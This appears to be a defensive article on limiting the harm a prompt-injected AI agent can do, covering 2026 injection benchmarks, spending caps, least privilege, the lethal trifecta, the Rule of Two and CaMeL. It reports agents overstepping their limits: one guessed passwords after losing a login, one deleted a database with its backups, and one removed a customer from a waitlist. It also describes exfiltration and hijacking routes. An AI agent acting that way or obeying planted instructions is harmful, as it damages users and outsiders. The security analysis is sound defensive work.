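# Spending caps, least privilege and other limits on the damage a hijacked AI agent can do

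## Why an agent's defences are assumed to fail sometimes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. On its own, a language model only produces text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page, sending an email, running a shell command or charging a payment card, and feeds the results back to the model as more text. The model then picks the next action, and this repeats until the task ends.

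Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, incoming mail, shared documents and code, comes from people its user has never met. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this content to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. An agent that follows those instructions has been hijacked. The attacker does not need to know who the victims are. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it.

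*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The agent has booking tools and, for unrelated purposes, a health-tracking tool. It makes the booking, but the booking tool's result contains an instruction, inserted by the researchers, to record some vital signs. A robust agent ignores the instruction and tells the user about the session, while a hijacked one calls the health tool and logs a blood pressure and heart rate that nobody measured. If the agent had access to a mailbox or payment card instead, the same failure could leak emails or move money.

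### Instructions and data in one stream

The flaw persists because the model receives everything as one sequence of text, including the developer's standing rules, the user's request and the web page the agent just opened. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. But the model has only learned that ranking, and nothing in its design enforces it. Databases once had a related weakness, SQL injection, because programs pasted visitors' input straight into database commands. Programmers learned to send the command and the input separately, so the database never executes the input. Commercial language models have no reliable equivalent.

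It would be hard to stop agents from following instructions in what they read, because that is part of what makes them useful. Someone who asks an agent to follow the setup steps in a manual wants it to take instructions from a document. Whether a given sentence is a legitimate step or an attack depends on what the user wanted and on whether the sentence is honest. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu describe how attacks have come to resemble social engineering, or talking people into things. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI one such attack on ChatGPT, written as an ordinary office email, that worked in half of the trials. To catch such an email, a filter has to do something close to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

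### What tests found in 2026

Developers defend agents by training models to ignore planted instructions and by running detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, on text returned by tools before the model acts on it. Some products also use a classifier to block outgoing actions that look dangerous. All of these defences rely on statistical systems, so they should be judged by their error rates.

Defences are usually measured by the attack success rate. This can mean the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wants, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts works. For the same test, the rate per scenario is always at least as high as the rate per attack. Vendors quote both, so it is easy to compare two different kinds of figure by mistake.

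One of the main current benchmarks comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, reported on one such contest. The resulting benchmark had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which its makers chose because they carried over well from one model to another. An attack succeeds if it causes harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making an unintended payment.

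Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, on this benchmark, an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. For Terra and Luna, less capable models in the same family, the attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 30.4% and 43.9% of cases. Anthropic was comparing its own models with its rivals', but the Claude models were tested without additional safeguards, while the others were tested as their makers offer them to the public.

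By September, Opus 5 scored worse on the benchmark, which Gray Swan had enlarged to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 4.8% within 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The best model from any other company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The new attacks probably account for most of the rise for Opus 5, though Anthropic had also begun to test with classifiers that hand some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Newer models have since replaced several of those in these comparisons.

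These rates are low for the leading models, but they come from attacks that people had already written against other models. A more determined attacker succeeds more often. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves by trial and error. In July an early version beat Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts on coding tasks. In September Anthropic reported on a version with longer training and a wider variety of attacks. It beat Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts and succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic's probes cut the rate to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

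Anthropic treats this as a stress test, with some reason. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, and gave it 200 tries at each. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. The older fallback model may also have answered some of the requests, although attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself too. Still, within about two months, two attackers from the same firm had success rates of under 1% and over 90% against the same model. That difference is a reason not to treat any single rate as a property of the model.

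In a November 2026 study, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on their company's own model. They built 100 scenarios of the tutoring kind and had a swarm of 16 AI agents attack each one. The agents worked in eight pairs, testing candidate texts, sharing notes and looking up the best candidates so far. They shared a budget of 320 queries per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the target had resisted every attempt in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after all 320.

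The study gave the attacker harmless goals to test whether a model respects its user's authority over stray text in a tool result. The target therefore could not refuse simply because a request was harmful, as it might if told to mail passwords to strangers. The study also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. A deployed Gemini agent facing a harmful request would presumably do better. In a side experiment on an older public benchmark, with Google's outside defences on, a version of the swarm broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. In the main set-up, the same attacking model had broken it in roughly nine out of ten scenarios within 150 queries. The tasks and query budgets differ too much to attribute the gap to the outside defences alone.

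Three Gemini Flash models, which are weaker attackers, each ran the swarm against Argon, and none succeeded in any scenario within 150 queries. This is reassuring about attackers with modest means, but less so about the future, because attackers will get better models too.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker seldom stops at one attempt. If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. For GPT-5.6 Sol, p is 0.031 and n is 15, which gives 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, compared with a measured figure of 20.0%.

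The gap shows that the attempts were not independent. The agent's defences are much weaker against some combinations of scenario and attack than others, and successes are concentrated there. In an invented case, each attempt works 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never works in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 3.1%, the same as Sol's. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds in about nine in ten of the weak scenarios, or about 20% of all scenarios. The true spread is surely less tidy, but any uneven spread of this sort makes the measured figure lower than the formula's. With 100 attempts, the formula gives 96%, while the invented case gives 22%.

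Anthropic published a real case of such clustering. In tests of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of them were in a single scenario, where 7.5% of attempts worked. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine of the scenarios would have had at least one.

Older figures show how the gap grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives results at 1 and 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards.

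| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
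| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | Anthropic |

The average is therefore a poor guide for someone deploying an agent. Their deployment resembles only one or a few of the scenarios, and they do not know beforehand whether it is among the weak ones, where a handful of attempts may be enough to hijack the agent.

Clustering also matters to an organisation that runs many agents. Suppose the same planted email reaches a thousand inboxes, each with an agent on the same model, and the average success rate is 0.1%. The expected number of hijacked agents is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. But because the agents are nearly identical and read the same text, the organisation should expect either none to be hijacked or many at once.

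The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chances, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing. In the study by Kurakin and colleagues, the swarm broke 13 of 100 scenarios with its first 150 queries and 21 of the remaining 87 with the next 170. A fixed list of attacks would normally show diminishing returns, since the weak scenarios fall first, but here the returns rose. The counts are small, but the rise is consistent with the logs, which show that once Argon's agents had tried the strategies prepared for them, they checked one another's results more often and concentrated on the promising leads.

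### Least privilege

If some attacks will get through, the harm they do depends on what the agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, argues that developers must treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. On this view, work on more robust models should continue but is not enough on its own.

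A limit here means a restriction enforced outside the model, so it holds whatever the model decides. For example, a card issuer that declines every charge above $50 will do so even if planted text has persuaded the agent to attempt one. Some limits cap what an agent can spend or reach, and others restrict how data flows between its tools.

The standard rule for setting limits is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the rule its classic statement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, their 1975 survey of ways to protect users' information from one another on shared computers. They wrote that every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They justified the rule mainly by its ability to limit the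 damage from an accident or error, and compared it to the military practice of telling people only what they need to know. The same reasoning applies whether the cause is a bug, a careless operator or a stranger's email that misleads a language model.

OpenAI makes much the same case by comparing agents with human staff. A customer service worker might be trusted to hand out refunds and gift cards according to the employer's rules. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or make threats, and the employer has to expect that this will sometimes work. The company therefore also uses software to cap the refunds each customer can receive and to flag likely phishing emails, which limits how much money it loses when one worker is deceived. OpenAI advises developers to ask which controls a human in the same position would have, and to build those.

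If anything, the comparison with human workers understates the need for limits on agents. A hundred agents running on the same model might all believe the same deceptive letter and act on it within minutes, whereas a hundred workers would not all believe it, and one who did might tell colleagues about it.

### Whether better models will make limits unnecessary

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. Eleven months later Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who found Opus 5's resistance to injection more exciting than any of its test scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded. Limits may therefore be a stopgap, and they slow agents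 down and stop them from finishing some legitimate tasks.

The best models no longer obey whatever a web page tells them, so limits can't be justified on that ground. But the browser result is weaker support for dropping limits than it looks. Opus 5 had no failures when the probes and the action classifier were on. With those off, Anthropic found that 3.70% of attempts succeeded, spread over 11 scenarios. Even with both on, no failures in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, assuming the 129 are a fair sample of what agents meet in use. The coding results from September, against the stronger version of Shade, give reason to doubt that assumption.

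An agent's resistance to hijacking also depends on which model runs it. Shadwell and Spânu expect a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but say that using one is not always feasible or worth the cost. Many deployers choose cheaper or open-weight models. Kurakin and colleagues found that the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted the Argon swarm in 5% of scenarios or fewer within 150 queries. A deployer who pays for the most robust model may still have some requests answered by another. Anthropic reported that when the stronger Shade attacked Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, all through requests that a classifier had passed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

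Limits also guard against damage an agent does without being hijacked. During an evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service and started guessing common passwords. No attacker had told it to, so even perfect resistance to planted instructions would not have prevented this, but a lockout after a few wrong passwords might have.

The more robust the model, the looser the limits can be. If an agent gives way once in a thousand attempts rather than once in thirty, its deployer can reasonably accept a higher worst-case loss, meaning the most harm a fully hijacked agent could do before someone stops it. For an agent that only reads public pages and writes summaries, the model's own resistance may be nearly enough. But an agent that can empty a bank account needs a limit on losses even at Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% per attempt, because emails with planted instructions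 cost almost nothing to send and one success could take the whole balance.

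## Listing what the agent could do and adding up the worst case

To work out the worst-case loss, a deployer has to start by listing the agent's privileges, which cover everything it is able to do and not only what it is meant to do. An assistant that answers customer emails can usually also delete them, forward them and search them for passwords. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, treats an agent's privileges as directly determining how much risk it can introduce.

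### The inventory

1. List every tool the agent can call and every credential it holds. A credential is a key, token or password that a service accepts as proof of the right to act.
2. Write down the worst single use of each.
3. Estimate how often the agent could repeat that use.
4. Estimate how long it could go on before someone noticed and stopped it.
5. Note whether anyone could undo the result.

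The total for each entry is the loss per use, times the uses per hour, times the hours until someone steps in, unless the agent runs out of things to take first. If nobody checks an agent's work from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, it runs unwatched for 63 hours. At six purchases an hour of $500 each, the formula gives $189,000, but a card with a $10,000 limit runs out after 20 purchases, in a little over three hours. An agent that forwards two emails a second gets through a mailbox of 40,000 messages in under six hours. In both cases, the loss is complete long before anyone checks on Monday. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that agents act so fast that oversight struggles to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

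Deployers are likely to be too optimistic about step four. In one scenario in the six agencies' guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The harm can also come weeks after the attack, as when a planted document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences a later, unrelated session (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). It is safer to assume that the logs will show nothing odd and that the first sign will be a card statement or a customer's complaint.

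For step five, someone has to notice the loss in time and be able to repair it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate the recoverable share of a loss as the chance of detecting it in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. With illustrative chances of 90% and 80%, the firm recovers 72% on average. But a capable attacker suppresses logs and tries to act faster than the firm can make repairs, so both chances fall just when the loss is largest. For a worst-case estimate, it is better to count only remedies the agent can't interfere with, such as a backup under a separate login.

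The inventory needs to cover harm to outsiders as well as harm to whoever deployed the agent. *Owner-Harm* (2026) sets out a threat model for harm to the deployer, whether the agent causes it alone or an attacker manipulates the agent into causing it. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The harm was small and nobody had hijacked the agent, but an inventory limited to the user's own losses would have missed it.

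### Indirect reach

A hijacked agent can reach more than the tools on its list. Many services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. An agent that can read a mailbox can therefore get into every account whose password can be reset through it, unless the account also requires something else, such as a code from a phone. A general shell runs any command with the rights of some user of the computer, so an agent with a shell can open whatever that user can open, including saved keys to other systems.

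*SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agents' interactions, cites work that defines the scope of an attack as every resource a subject can reach in a graph of permissions. Working this out on paper means listing what each credential opens, then what each of those things opens, and so on until nothing new appears.

Skipping this inventory can lead to serious losses. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recounts a practitioner's report that an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, along with its backups, because the same credentials reached both. This is one self-reported case, so it can't show how often such losses happen, but it illustrates how they can be overlooked. An inventory would list the database and its backups as separate entries, and only tracing the credentials would show that both could be lost together. Jarmak adds that an agent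 might also gain access indirectly by taking on an administrator's role, editing an access policy, fetching a stored token or asking a more powerful service to act for it.

Agents can also reach things through people and other agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve someone else's access. Parisel also counts other agents' permissions as within reach if the first agent can write where they read or can exchange messages with them, and if the combined permissions span enough of the organisation to matter. This screen is deliberately cautious, since a connection between two agents does not prove that an attack could pass from one to the other. The caution seems justified for shared files, because a hijacked agent that can write to a folder can plant instructions there for a colleague's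 agent to read.

### Four kinds of harm

The entries are easier to weigh if the deployer sorts them into money lost, data disclosed, things destroyed and access widened. One credential can appear under several headings. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can disclose messages, delete them, and use them to get into other accounts. Read-only access prevents the deletion, but as Jarmak notes, anything an agent can read may also leave through its output.

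Widened access is the easiest to underestimate, because the harm depends on what the attacker does next. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and access requests went into the lowest tier, which covers 60% of requests and which the agent handles without an engineer. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but if the agent is hijacked, changing the password back doesn't undo the exposure of anything an intruder read in the meantime.

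Money is the only kind of loss with a built-in maximum in the same unit as the harm, such as a card's limit or an account's balance. The number of messages in a mailbox doesn't measure the possible harm, because one message with a client's medical history may matter more than 39,999 others. The harm from destroying a file depends on who needed it. Even for money, the maximum covers only the account it belongs to. A card limit doesn't stop customers from paying a false invoice sent from the firm's real address.

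Nagaraj and Lee object to converting every harm into dollars and adding up the total. They argue that no defensible exchange rate exists between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a compliance breach, and that fixing one only hides a value judgement inside a constant. *Bounded Agents* (2026) nevertheless puts all resources on one scale. Whoever runs the infrastructure gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent gets a budget that its actions use up. An attacker who takes over one agent in a chain can then reach only resources that are within that agent's permissions and whose scores fit the remaining budget. Software can enforce this guarantee, but its value depends on how accurate the scores are. For deciding whether to deploy an agent at all, it is more honest to list the four kinds of harm separately.

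### Expected loss

The worst case alone does not show how much a defence is worth. For harms measured in money, the usual tool is the expected loss:

expected loss = number of attacks faced × chance that one succeeds × loss from a success

If a firm receives 200 emails with planted instructions in a year, each email has a 0.1% chance of success, and each success costs the firm $10,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. Each kind of defence mainly reduces one of these three factors.

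| Defence | Factor it reduces | How |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only from known senders and sites | Number of attacks | Less planted text reaches the agent |
| Model training and detectors | Chance of success | The agent follows fewer planted instructions |
| Confirmation steps | Chance of success | A person can refuse the harmful action |
| Separated permissions, narrow credentials and sandboxes | Loss | A hijacked agent can reach less |
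| Spending caps | Loss | The issuer declines further charges |
| Reversible actions and faster alarms | Loss | The firm stops the agent sooner and recovers more |

The chance of success is the least reliable factor, because the test results in the previous section changed so much when the attacker improved. If the true chance in the example is 2% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss rises from $2,000 to $40,000 a year. If a limit caps the loss from each success at $200, the same error raises the expected loss from $40 to $800 a year.

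Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a check which correctly denies access 99% of the time still leaves attackers the other 1% to exploit. A ceiling on the loss holds whatever text an attacker plants. Ceilings can still fail, for example when someone raises a limit and forgets to lower it, or leaves a credential out of the inventory. But a deployer can find those errors by checking the limits and the inventory, without guessing what attackers will write.

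The formula also goes wrong if its figures come from ordinary use. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer service agent, 3% of them under attack. An attack made harmful actions more likely, recovery less likely and the damage wider, all at once. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure was $1,775. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% were under attack. The inputs were invented, so the size of the gap means little, but real attacks have the same combined effect. The last factor has to be the loss when an attacker is in control, which is usually much larger than the loss from a typical mistake.

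Deciding by the worst case alone would keep agents out of almost every working mailbox, because almost any of them contains something that could ruin somebody. Deployers also have to consider the chance that an attack succeeds, using the test results they have. But a low average loss doesn't protect a firm that could not survive a single $10,000 loss. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, recommends reducing both the risk and the impact. It adds that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of the technology.

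### One attack on many copies

One planted email can hijack many near-identical agents at once (see the previous section), so a company that sells the same agent to many customers faces correlated losses. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers, each with a card limited to $10,000, and an attacker sends all of them the same email. If each copy of the agent independently has a 0.1% chance of being hijacked, about ten customers lose their money, for a total of $100,000, and the total would almost never exceed $250,000. If the email hijacks either every copy or none, the expected loss is still $100,000, but it comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 million.

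Real fleets fall in between, since customers connect different tools and set different tasks. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, again with invented inputs, a fleet on one shared model needed roughly five times the financial reserve of a fleet of independent agents. Adding customers did not dilute the shared part of the risk. A vendor should therefore add up the worst cases of all its customers rather than assume that most will avoid a loss. A ceiling on each customer's loss still helps because it also limits the vendor's total loss. At $200 per customer, the vendor's worst case is $2 million.

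### A small firm's assistant

Suppose a small firm gives an AI assistant a mailbox of 40,000 messages, a company card with a $10,000 limit, an account at an online shop where the firm buys supplies, and write access to the staff's shared files. Nobody checks on the assistant between Friday evening and Monday morning. It reads mail from strangers, so anyone can try to hijack it.

The shop charges purchases to the same card, so the card and the shop account share one limit, and the worst case for purchases is $10,000, not $20,000. It could be higher over a longer period, because the limit becomes available again the next month if the firm's bank pays the card bill automatically and nobody reads the statement.

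The mailbox is the most dangerous item, although it has no price attached. If 30 of the firm's other accounts, including its accounting software, allow password resets through it with no further proof of identity, someone who hijacks the assistant could take over all of them. The assistant can also write to customers under the firm's name. Earlier versions of the shared files don't count as a backup if the assistant's own login can delete them.

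The table gives the firm's worst case before it sets any limits of its own. All the figures are illustrative.

| Kind of harm | How a hijacked assistant could cause it | Worst case over one weekend | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost | Buying with the card, directly or through the shop account | $10,000 | Partly, if the issuer or the shop gives refunds |
| Money lost | Sending customers false invoices | No fixed ceiling | Seldom, once customers have paid |
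| Data disclosed | Forwarding mail and shared files | 40,000 messages and every shared file | No |
| Things destroyed | Deleting mail and overwriting shared files | 40,000 messages and every shared file | Only from backups the assistant can't reach |
| Access widened | Resetting passwords through the mailbox | 30 other accounts, and whatever each of them opens | The passwords, yes, but not what an intruder has already seen or done |

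## Keeping dangerous combinations of access apart

The small firm's assistant is dangerous mostly because one program holds all of its permissions. If it could read mail from strangers but do nothing except show the owner a summary, a planted email could produce a misleading summary and little else. If it could buy supplies with the company card but read only what the owner typed, strangers would have no way to give it instructions. When it can both read strangers' mail and use the card, anyone who can email the firm can try to spend its money, even though neither permission has grown.

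A deployer can therefore keep both abilities and lower the worst-case loss by splitting them between agents that can't pass instructions to each other. The split counts as a limit if ordinary software enforces it, for example by not giving a payment tool to the agent that reads mail.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant text instructing an agent with all three to fetch the data and send it back. Removing any one of the three prevents this, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out.

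It is easy to overlook the ways an agent can send stolen data out. Any tool that requests a web page can do it by putting the data in the address. Loading an image can leak data the same way, as can showing the user a link, if they click it. A single tool can also provide all three kinds of access. Willison cites GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that exposed that code.

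Willison argues that blocking an agent from sending data out usually reduces its usefulness the least. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound network requests. Planted text can still distort an answer in this mode, but data has fewer ways to reach an attacker. The setting also disables some features, and OpenAI's head of security recommended it only for people at elevated risk.

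Partly restricting an agent's ability to send data out can still let private data leak. Claude's page-fetching tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that planted text could not make it build a new address out of private data. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, had exploited this with a site full of links. The agent's choice of which links to follow could spell out information, and Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

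In August an Anthropic employee suggested that the company had defeated the trifecta in Claude Code, its coding agent. An outside firm had tried 720 attacks across 72 scenarios against three Claude models, and none succeeded. The models were running in a mode that allows or blocks actions without asking the user. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He pointed out that a planted instruction to install a software package can look like an ordinary set-up step, and the package can then steal the data itself. He decided to look harder for ways to run agents without access to anything harmful.

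### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, meaning alter something outside itself, or communicate externally.

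If a task needs all three, the agent should not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. Without A, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches it. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real inbox. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

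The two lists are similar but cover different harms. Suppose an agent reads strangers' web pages and can delete a company's production database, but cannot send data out. It lacks the trifecta's third part, so it can't be used to steal data. But it has all three properties under Meta's rule, because the database is a sensitive system and deleting it changes state.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
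|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Theft of private data | The most serious results of prompt injection, including damage and unwanted actions |
| What the agent can access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Send data out | Send data out or change state |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

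The rule applies to a session, so an agent can change which two properties it has partway through. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the internet and then gains access to internal systems, with its communication switched off. Communication has to stay off because planted text from the browsing phase may still be in the agent's context. Shared files raise the same concern between sessions. Suppose an agent that reads the web saves notes where an agent with access to the firm's accounts will read them. Each agent appears to have only two properties, but the second has all three unless its developer treats the notes as untrusted.

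Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule's inclusion of state changes, because the trifecta had covered only data theft. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the pairing of untrusted inputs with the power to change state as "safe", even though that pairing can do harm without any private data. One of the rule's co-writers agreed, and the label became "lower risk". Meta's side also replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change things only where little is at stake, such as inside a tight sandbox. They described the rule as a minimum, not as sufficient security.

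This answers the objection, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". Few people would have called a gym's booking system sensitive, yet the assistant in the previous section used one to remove another customer from a waiting list. The rule works better if a deployer counts a system as sensitive whenever a wrong change to it could hurt anyone, including outsiders.

### Sources and sinks

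Counting an agent's properties shows that it is dangerous, but not where to intervene. To find where, OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, an older technique from software security. An attacker needs a source, a sink and a path between them. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party.

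For the firm's assistant, the sources include incoming email, attachments that staff save to the shared files, and product pages at the online shop. The sinks include making payments, sending email, deleting files and opening password-reset links. Since a hijacked model may do anything its tools allow, every source that reaches the model connects to every sink it controls. The deployer then looks for the easiest place to cut each path.

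- From email to the card: a separate agent does the buying and never reads mail.
- From email to the firm's other accounts: the mail system withholds password-reset messages from the assistant.
- From one customer's email to another customer's data: the assistant sees only the correspondence of the person it is answering.

Letting the assistant reply only to the person who wrote in would not be enough to block the last path, because that person may be the attacker.

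Some paths are too useful to remove, so developers add a check to them. OpenAI reports that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to extract secrets from a conversation, and that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. For the rest, it built Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to reach a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tries another way to continue. This is less reliable than removing the path because it depends on recognising the information.

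### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern makes the agent less general.

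| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Reacting to results, and any action not on the list | Get the wrong item chosen, if planted text is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Changing the plan after reading something | Alter the content that goes into a planned call |
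| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns something narrow, such as yes or no | Free-form findings, and comparing documents while reading them | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools | Letting the planner read what it is working on | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model extracts |
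| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Steps that nobody could foresee when writing the program | Alter the content that passes through the program |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Answers that take account of the user's exact words | Influence the query itself |

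Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing one named address. Text planted in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient or a third step, but it can change the body of the email, and the same is true under code-then-execute.

The choice of pattern depends on the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten case studies. They find that an email and calendar assistant could use plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute, but they list only dual LLM for a software engineering agent, which constantly reads other people's code and documentation.

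### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines code-then-execute with tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example from the original paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

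The privileged model sees this request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
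```

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the first line. It stores the notes and tags them with their origin and with who may read them.
2. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts an address only in the format of an address.
3. The interpreter records that both values came from the notes, so they are as untrustworthy as the notes.
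4. It fetches the document, which has its own tag listing permitted readers.
5. Before sending, it checks a policy. If the address is a known and trusted one, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. A planted instruction to forward the firm's accounts would do nothing, because the program has no line that forwards accounts and the quarantined model cannot add one. The attacker might instead replace Bob's address. The dual LLM pattern alone would not stop this, because the privileged model would pass along the false address without seeing it and the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL records where the address came from, so its policy check can catch the substitution.

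Only the privileged model chooses actions, and it reads only trusted text. Outside data can fill in values and determine which of the alternatives already in the program is used, but it cannot create a new action. This property is called control-flow integrity. The recipient check is a separate protection, and it depends on someone having written a sensible policy.

### Labelling data with FIDES

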